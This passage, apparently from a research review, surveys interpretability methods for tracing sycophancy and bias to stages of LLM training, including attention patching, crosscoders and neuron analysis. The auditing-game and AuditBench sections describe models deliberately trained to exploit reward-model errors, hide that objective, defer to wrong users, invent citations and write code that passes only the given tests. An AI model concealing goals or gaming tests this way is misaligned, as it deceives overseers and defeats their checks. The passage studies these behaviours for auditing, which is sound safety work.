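These results seem to conflict with a simple comparison of checkpoints, in which several base models hardly cave and their assistant versions cave often. The apparent conflict arises because most comparisons use the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. Many base models can't answer questions in this format, so they have no correct answers to abandon.

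Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in plain text, which both kinds of model can process. They counted only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue. The table shows how often each version followed the cue once it was added.

| Model | Chat format: base | Chat format: assistant | Plain text: base | Plain text: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
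| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |

In chat format, post-training seems to increase bias in all four models. In plain text, it clearly reduces bias in two of them, and the small reduction in Gemma 2 2B could be chance. Only OLMo 2 still becomes more biased, and that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the model's written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. Two Qwen2.5 models showed no increase in either format.

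The chat-format figures also rest on only 31 to 51 questions per model, because the base models answered so few correctly. Anyone who compares a base model with an assistant should therefore report how often each answers correctly without the cue.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

Users talk to assistants in chat format, so what makes a model follow cues there still matters. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. On 400 questions where Meta's Llama assistant had followed the cue, these models chose the cued answer 86 to 94 percent of the time. The full Tülu SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80 percent of the time. Even fine-tuning on 200 coding examples produced rates of 81 to 91 percent.

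Patching the eight heads found in Meta's assistant reversed 54 to 73 percent of the switches in the models tuned on ordinary examples, and 37 to 58 percent in those tuned on code. The tuned models therefore used largely the same heads.

An experiment with dialogue turns suggests that the 200 examples did more than make caving possible by teaching the model to answer in chat format. The researchers put the same eight exchanges before a question, either as chat turns or as plain questions and answers inside one message. On 41 items that the base model answered correctly with both versions, it caved on 19 after the chat turns and on none after the plain text. The comparison needs repeating because it covers only 11 different questions and was not part of the original plan.

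This is a difficult case for data attribution. The bias appears in chat format during SFT, but none of the examples demonstrates it, and almost any assistant data might have the same effect. Similarly, Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the habits they were studying. Removing the examples that an influence method ranked highest would probably change the bias little.

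### The effect of cues grows in the last stage

Gupta and colleagues next compared DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 with the final models trained from them. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option it pointed to. The table shows how much this effect grew, in percentage points, during the last stage of training on up to four sets of questions.

| Model | Cues of varying strength | The four original cues | Two new kinds of cue | Arithmetic |
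|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | – | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.1 | – | – | – |

The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests. Eleven of the increases were still significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the exception was OLMo 2 13B's increase of 0.9 points. The effect did not grow in the 70B model, but this is weak evidence about larger models, because the last stage changed the 8B model's weights 45 times as much as the 70B model's.

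Both pipelines end with RLVR, so a reward model that had learned from human raters to favour agreement is unlikely to have caused this increase. Yang and colleagues also found that agreement with users' opinions in OLMo 3 7B rose most during RLVR. Neither study explains why. Perhaps training on problems with checkable answers rewards close attention to everything in the prompt, including misleading parts, but nobody has tested this.

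The table also doesn't measure the effect of DPO, because the comparison starts after that step. The researchers tested DPO only in Zephyr, an open model with no reinforcement learning stage. The effect of cues rose by 4.9 points from SFT to DPO, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Meta's assistant has the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, but cues affected it by 15 to 16 points less than they affected the final Tülu model. The increase therefore doesn't mean that every assistant ends up more easily swayed than Tülu's.

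### Swapping attention between checkpoints

To find where the last stage made its difference, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns, meaning the full set of weights that the heads give to the tokens. They ran the same prompt through the DPO and final checkpoints and recorded both sets of patterns. They then ran one checkpoint again, replacing its patterns in six middle layers with those of the other checkpoint, the donor. Everything else in the calculation used the first checkpoint's own weights. The measure of success is

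share moved = (effect after swap − original effect) / (donor's effect − original effect)

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer by 20 percentage points in the DPO checkpoint and by 26 in the final one. If the increase is 24 points when the DPO checkpoint uses the final model's attention, the swap reproduces 4 points of the 6-point difference, or 67 percent.

In tests where the user suggested an answer, the swap moved 72 to 73 percent of the difference in Tülu 3 8B (57 questions) and 61 to 62 percent in OLMo 2 7B (54 questions). It worked about equally well in both directions, and the models still answered correctly without a suggested answer.

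When the researchers swapped only the queries in OLMo 2, they still moved 54 to 57 percent of the difference. This suggests that the last stage mainly changed which information the model attends to. However, a layer's attention also depends on what earlier layers computed. The swap shows how the difference reaches the answer, but the weights that changed may be in earlier layers.

### Controls that failed

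Replacing attention in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced attention in random sets of layers as controls, and decided in advance that the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. The Tülu model failed this test. Some of its control sets included layer 17, which contains the head that restored the most answers in Llama, and those sets moved 63 to 74 percent of the difference.

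Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64 to 68 percent. Swapping it together with the six middle layers moved 88 to 89 percent, much less than the sum of their separate effects, so the middle layers probably act partly through layer 17. The researchers then swapped 20 new random sets of layers in each model, excluding all the layers known to matter, and every set moved less than 30 percent.

The second set of controls makes a reasonable case that the effect is specific to these layers. But the researchers excluded layer 17 after seeing results on the same questions, so a test on new questions would be more convincing. This exclusion broke one of the 13 rules, set in advance, that their appendix lists as unmet. It's good that they published the list, but that many unmet rules is a reason to treat the finer details of the mechanism as provisional.

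### Free-form answers and other kinds of pressure

The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker outside multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues tested open trivia questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. Patching the heads restored 16 percent of the changed answers in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1 to 7 percent for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, it restored 7 percent, barely more than the best random set.

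The heads mattered more when a user challenged a correct answer and the model withdrew it. Patching reversed 75 percent of these withdrawals in Gemma and 44 percent in Llama, though the Llama result missed the researchers' 50 percent threshold. None of these tests involved praise or advice, so the heads may have little to do with the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o.

Other work suggests that a model can become less sycophantic while keeping the mechanism behind sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, across 12 open models, agreeing with a false statement and lying rely on the same small set of attention heads. Sycophancy fell about tenfold from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, but interventions on the mechanism had a stronger effect in the newer model. Probes for sycophancy also kept working after DPO meant to reduce it. A different prompt or further training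 might therefore bring the behaviour back, even in a model with a low sycophancy score.

Suppressing the mechanism directly also removes useful behavior. When Gupta and colleagues cut attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its strength in Gemma 2 2B, they removed 75 percent of the caving caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76 percent of the benefit from correct ones. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when they removed the direction for agreement from reward models.

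### One dictionary for two models

Patching tests parts that researchers already suspect. A crosscoder searches more broadly by learning a single dictionary of features for two models. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature has one activation, f, and two directions, one for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_i·d_i(base) + constant

h_tuned ≈ Σ f_i·d_i(tuned) + constant

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature:

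tuned share = length of d_i(tuned) / (length of d_i(base) + length of d_i(tuned))

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A share near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added it, and a share near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features a crosscoder shows as new in the tuned model are often present in the base model too. The original kind of crosscoder gives each feature a direction in each model. It keeps features sparse with a penalty equal to each feature's activation times the sum of its two directions' lengths. Suppose both models represent praise for the user with a direction of length 1, and the activation is 3. One shared feature has a penalty of 3·(1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty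 of 3·(1 + 0) + 3·(0 + 1) = 6. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may split praise into two features, which makes the tuned model's feature look new. The penalty can also shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero when the base model uses it only weakly.

A newer method, BatchTopK, drops this penalty and allows only a fixed number of features to be active on average. Splitting praise into two features now uses up two of the allowed features instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. The researchers compared the methods on the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the assistant under the original penalty were also present in the base model, whereas most of those that seemed unique under BatchTopK were absent from it.

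They then tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the assistant's remaining layers. Using BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 features with the highest tuned shares and split them in half. Near the start of a response, adding the half with the higher shares closed 50 percent of the gap between this hybrid model's predictions and the assistant's, compared with 6 percent for the other half.

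One of the assistant's features activates when the user says something false, and someone investigating the Great Wall response would want to examine a feature like this. But 40 percent of the assistant-only features activate mainly on chat-format markers, so some apparent differences between a base model and an assistant may be differences in how they handle the format, as with the misleading results for caving. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text.

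Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, and most of what two related models compute is the same. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this found more of the true differences but usually produced more false ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a training term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. This helped it find small changes from narrow fine-tuning in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Preference training can also make small changes, so if a standard crosscoder finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't change.

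### What SFT and reinforcement learning add

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT and RLVR applied to the same base model. They trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B on 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT used worked solutions written by a larger model, while RLVR used solutions that the models wrote themselves. Because the study used RLVR, its results don't directly describe RLHF.

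Most features had a tuned share near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features with shares above 0.8, some of them almost unique to the tuned model, and nearly eliminated some of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning produced very few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once also showed that SFT adds many features, while reinforcement learning mostly changes the strength of shared ones.

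Many of the 50 features most specific to the SFT model were already on that list early in training and stayed there, but the equivalent list for reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end. Examining only one checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning could therefore give a misleading account of what the training changed.

These results fit the evidence that RLVR strengthened an existing mechanism for following cues. But Shi and colleagues used a kind of penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model. Although they applied the same penalty to both kinds of training, it may have exaggerated the difference if SFT changed the models more than RLVR did.

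SFT also used a learning rate 50 times higher and text from another model. The contrast may come partly from these choices rather than from the difference between imitation and reward. To test this, one could run SFT on the base model's own correct solutions, with a learning rate that changes the weights about as much as reinforcement learning did. Repeating the experiment with a reward model fitted to human comparisons would show whether RLHF also mostly reuses existing features.

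### Imitating preference training with readable features

Instead of comparing two models, researchers can restrict training so that it can change only features with labels. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this with the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They froze each model and trained a small network, called an adapter, to adjust the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer:

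new activation = old activation + Σ v_i·d_i

The adapter sets the amounts v_i for each token. Most are zero; a positive amount strengthens a feature and a negative one weakens it. The researchers trained the adapter with SimPO on UltraFeedback pairs, using labels from ArmoRM, the reward model with named objectives.

A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concerned formatting, punctuation and document structure, while alignment features concerned subjects such as honesty, safety and ethics. The researchers switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the training loss. They also trained new adapters that couldn't use the style features.

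| SimPO loss (lower is better) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style features undid 58 percent of the improvement in the loss, while switching off the alignment features undid 1 percent. In the 9B model, the figures were 21 and 6 percent. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to use presentation as a substitute for quality.

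However, the last row shows that a new adapter for the 9B model did almost as well without any style features, so the original adapter relied on features that weren't necessary for similar performance. The other features the new adapter used may have been related to style in ways their labels didn't show, or it may have learned another way to tell chosen from rejected responses.

The adapter also reproduces the effects of ordinary preference training poorly. It reduced the share of school mathematics problems the 9B model solved in one benchmark from 76 percent to zero, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended answers, from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. The same model with ordinary SimPO training still solved 78 percent of the mathematics problems. The adapter had evidently lowered the loss in a way that ruined the model's answers, and ordinary training may not rely on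 the same features.

Still, the experiment gives investigators reason to check whether the pairs, or ArmoRM's labels for them, reward formatting. A team could test the labels by having people judge the same pairs and training a new adapter on their choices. If the new adapter relied much less on style, ArmoRM's labels would be a likely source of the bias.

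## How far these methods can be trusted in large models

Researchers have tested whether people and AI agents can find a planted fault without knowing what it is. Goodfire's goblin experiment didn't test this.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a fault closely related to preference training. They trained it on documents describing errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded, so it had evidently learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

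*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

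The game had only four teams, too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The fault was also easier to trace than most, because documents in the training data described the errors in plain language, and preference pairs contain no such descriptions.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't play an auditing game again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour by SFT, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either more SFT or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.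 The combinations produced 56 models.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After questioning a target model, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
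| Chat, plus many messages the target wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were chosen for the target | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat, mainly because the agent rarely used them well.

Tools that examine activations helped only with some models. On models that learned the behaviour from documents and were trained with SFT not to confess it, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

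One target model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it could also use a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

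AuditBench measures whether an investigator agent can name a behaviour, which is only the first step in tracing it. The agent didn't have to identify the training stage or examples that taught the behaviour. The behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than habits that emerge from a full training run. Even so, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

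### When a bias has no single source

In these tests, the researchers had planted each behaviour, so each had a definite cause. An ordinary bias may come from several causes working together, such as a reward gap and strong optimisation.

Suppose a team could train four versions of an assistant, one for each combination of a base model with or without a tendency toward flattery and preference labels with or without bias. In the second column of this invented example, the two causes strengthen each other, and in the third, either cause is enough by itself.

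| Causes present | Sycophantic answers, causes reinforce each other | Sycophantic answers, either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Base-model tendency only | 15% | 60% |
| Biased labels only | 15% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the second column, correcting the labels alone lowers sycophancy from 60 to 15 percent, a drop of 45 points. Replacing the base model instead has the same effect. The two drops add up to 90 points, although the two causes together raised sycophancy by only 55. If the team starts with neither cause and adds one, sycophancy rises by only 10 points. An investigator could therefore correctly attribute either 45 points or 10 to the labels.

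The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the orders in which the causes could be added. The labels add 10 points if they come first and 45 if they come second, so their share is

(10 + 45)/2 = 27.5 points

The base model's share is also 27.5, and the shares add up to 55. The shares are a reasonable way to divide the total, but they don't predict what a repair will do. In the third column, the labels add 55 points if they come first and none if they come second, so the shares are again 27.5 each. But correcting the labels alone would change nothing in this case, which may be one reason filtering failed in most of Rosser and Lee's tests. The original four percentages are therefore more useful than the shares to a team choosing a fix.

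The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the second column, each cause alone adds 10 percentage points to the rate of sycophancy, so addition predicts 25 percent with both. But optimisation multiplies odds, and each cause alone multiplies the odds of sycophancy by about 3.4, so multiplying twice predicts 37 percent. Some of the apparent interaction therefore comes from measuring in percentage points, though the actual rate of 60 percent is still well above either prediction.

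A full version of this experiment would need at least 16 training runs, one for each combination of four possible sources (the base model, the preference pairs, the way the reward model is fitted and the strength of optimisation). Repeating runs with different random seeds would add more. The team must also choose a replacement for each suspected cause. The base model, for example, has to be replaced with another model, which may have tendencies of its own.

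### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Explanations based on features also depend on which of several equally accurate dictionaries the researchers happened to train.

Suppose a reward model's final activation has two numbers, one for praise and one for agreement. Some responses only praise the user and have the activation (1, 0). Others praise and agree, and have the activation (1, 1). The reward adds 0.5 for praise and 0.1 for agreement. One dictionary has a feature for each property. Another has a feature for praise and a feature for praise combined with agreement, which points along (1, 1). Both rebuild every activation perfectly, but they explain the reward of a response that praises and agrees differently:

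| Feature | Contribution, first dictionary | Contribution, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 0.1 | not in the dictionary |
| Praise with agreement | not in the dictionary | 0.6 |
| Total reward | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An investigator with the second dictionary might conclude that praise alone didn't matter here. Training would favour this dictionary because the usual penalty on total activation is smaller for it. With directions of length 1, the first dictionary requires two activations of 1 for this response, a total of 2, while the second requires a single activation of about 1.41. Retraining with a different dictionary size or penalty could change the explanation even though the reward model stayed the same.

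Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, connect this kind of ambiguity to false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues say that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

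One way to test a method for explaining a biased reward model would be to fit a second reward model to the same pairs with shuffled labels, then apply the method to that model. If it produced an equally convincing account of what raters prefer, the original account would be weak evidence of their preferences.

### Simple probes do as well

Features could be useful without being the model's own concepts if they helped researchers do something better than simpler tools can. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeating the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared probes trained on a small number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained directly on the activations.

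To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did no better than ordinary probes when labels were randomly reversed, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples.

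SAE features also seemed promising for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, which is closer to tracing a bias. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

This is strong evidence against using an SAE to detect a property that researchers can already label, but weaker evidence against using one to find a property nobody has thought of, as Movva and colleagues did with the text of preference pairs.

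A clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature has much effect on the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions of its features predicted when the features were active, and on how well the features worked for steering. The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance (Kendall's tau of 0.30). When they kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared.

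### Reading the model's own neurons

Here, a neuron is one hidden unit in a layer. It computes a single number from the layer's input and adds that number times a fixed vector to the model's running total. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study. Many appeared to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

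Several studies from late 2026 argue that neurons are easier to understand than this suggests. That would help investigators, because neurons are part of the model itself, so they don't change when someone retrains an autoencoder and they introduce no reconstruction error.

Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

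The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of neurons also let another model predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But that test compared passages in which the neuron was active with random text. An investigator studying flattery would need to distinguish it from ordinary politeness, which is harder.

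In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. If sycophancy is spread out in the same way, investigators may be able to interpret each neuron involved but still have to examine a great many of them.

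The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study also found that Goodfire's headline figure, that the Qwen model kept 8 percent of its active neurons, left out a sub-network that processes every token. Including that sub-network raises the figure to about 18 percent.

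This means a complete account of one response from a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons per token. Most neurons could still have one job, though inneratom-ai has yet to test that claim. AI agents can write the descriptions, but someone still has to work out which neurons matter for the bias.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models and to detect harmful text. Steering worked about as well as it did with trained methods, but detection was usually worse than with classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These behaviours were planted too, so the comparison might work less well on a habit from ordinary preference training. Even a perfect description of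 the changed neurons would not show which preference pairs had changed them.

### The cost of larger models

Finding those pairs takes more computing power as models grow. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Storing a gradient for each of the 378,000 preference pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data would take about 53 petabytes. Compression solves most of the storage problem, as it did for Min and colleagues, but it doesn't remove the need to compute each gradient once.

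Gradient-based attribution computes a gradient for each preference example, as training does, so one pass through the data takes roughly as much compute as one pass of preference training. A company that can afford to train the model can probably afford this. Estimating a Hessian, comparing several methods and retraining to check the results all require more compute.

Retraining is most practical when the suspected cause is in the last stages of training. A team can rerun DPO without certain preference pairs, but testing the effect of part of the pretraining text would mean pretraining another base model. This is usually infeasible for large models, so investigators have to estimate the effect instead.

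Those estimates are still crude. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) used gradients to study which pretraining documents supported OLMo 3 7B's performance on tests of social reasoning and of science. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so the study added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. It checked the results with machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose what it learned from certain text. Unlearning topics with high scores, such as literature for social reasoning, lowered performance on the matching test more than random baselines did. Riedl calls this partial causal validation. Unlearning takes much less compute than pretraining again, but it may also damage abilities that the model learned from other text.

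Results from one model may not carry over to a larger one. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretraining examples that influence functions rank highly are relevant to the behaviour being studied. On average they were, but the kind and proportion of relevant examples varied with the behaviour, the model's size and the method. A team working on a large model should therefore test its method on that model before using it to trace a real bias, for example by planting a bias and checking whether the method finds it.

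### Private data and AI feedback

As with checkpoint comparisons, most outside researchers can't do any of this with the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a proprietary mix of public web text, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data generated inside the company. After pretraining, Anthropic used several techniques, including RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Outsiders can learn from this description where a bias could have entered, but they would need the data, the reward models and the earlier checkpoints to find out where it did.

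AI feedback has advantages for tracing bias. A human rater's reasons are usually lost, but a team can give an AI judge the same pair of responses with one property changed and see whether its choice changes. This requires the exact version of the judge and its instructions, so developers should save both.

AI feedback can also move the source of a bias outside the pipeline. If a judge model favours flattery because of its own preference training, tracing the bias to the judge's labels only leads to another model, often one from another company. Responses written by AI models present a similar problem. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes earlier research in which models trained on another model's responses picked up traits such as negative emotion and political censorship, even after researchers had removed the examples that obviously showed the trait.

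Rosser and colleagues note that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each example, can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. Attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. In a test on data poisoned by other researchers, they identified the planted trait without being told what it was. But they had a clean dataset for comparison, which a team with only its own production data may lack.

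### How Anthropic traced a switch into Russian

Companies can investigate their own models with access that outsiders lack, and Anthropic has published one such investigation. The system card for Opus 4.6 includes reviews of training data and case studies of odd behaviours, including unexpected switching between languages. A later paper explains how researchers found a cause.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the tool isn't limited to a fixed list of features.

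An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that this led them to malformed training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter summary for general readers, states that these malformed examples caused the behaviour. That is very plausible, because training on them would teach the model to do exactly what it did. The full paper lists training-data inspection, changes to prompts and other interpretability tools among its independent checks on the case studies. Retraining without the malformed examples would be a more direct test, and would also show whether they were the only cause. Most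 biases would be harder to trace than this one. Anyone who thought to compare the languages of prompts and responses could find the faulty examples with a simple search, whereas flattery leaves no such obvious mark in the data.

The tool has also had some success in an auditing test with a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. A commentary on the research, Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), puts the success rate at only 12 to 15 percent, though this is four to five times that of the baselines.

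Descriptions in fluent English are also easy to believe. The model that writes them first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used Qwen2.5 7B to test what happens when those guesses are wrong. A version that started from entirely implausible guesses rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. Anthropic's researchers could check the idea about Russian speakers against the training data, which an outsider wouldn't have.
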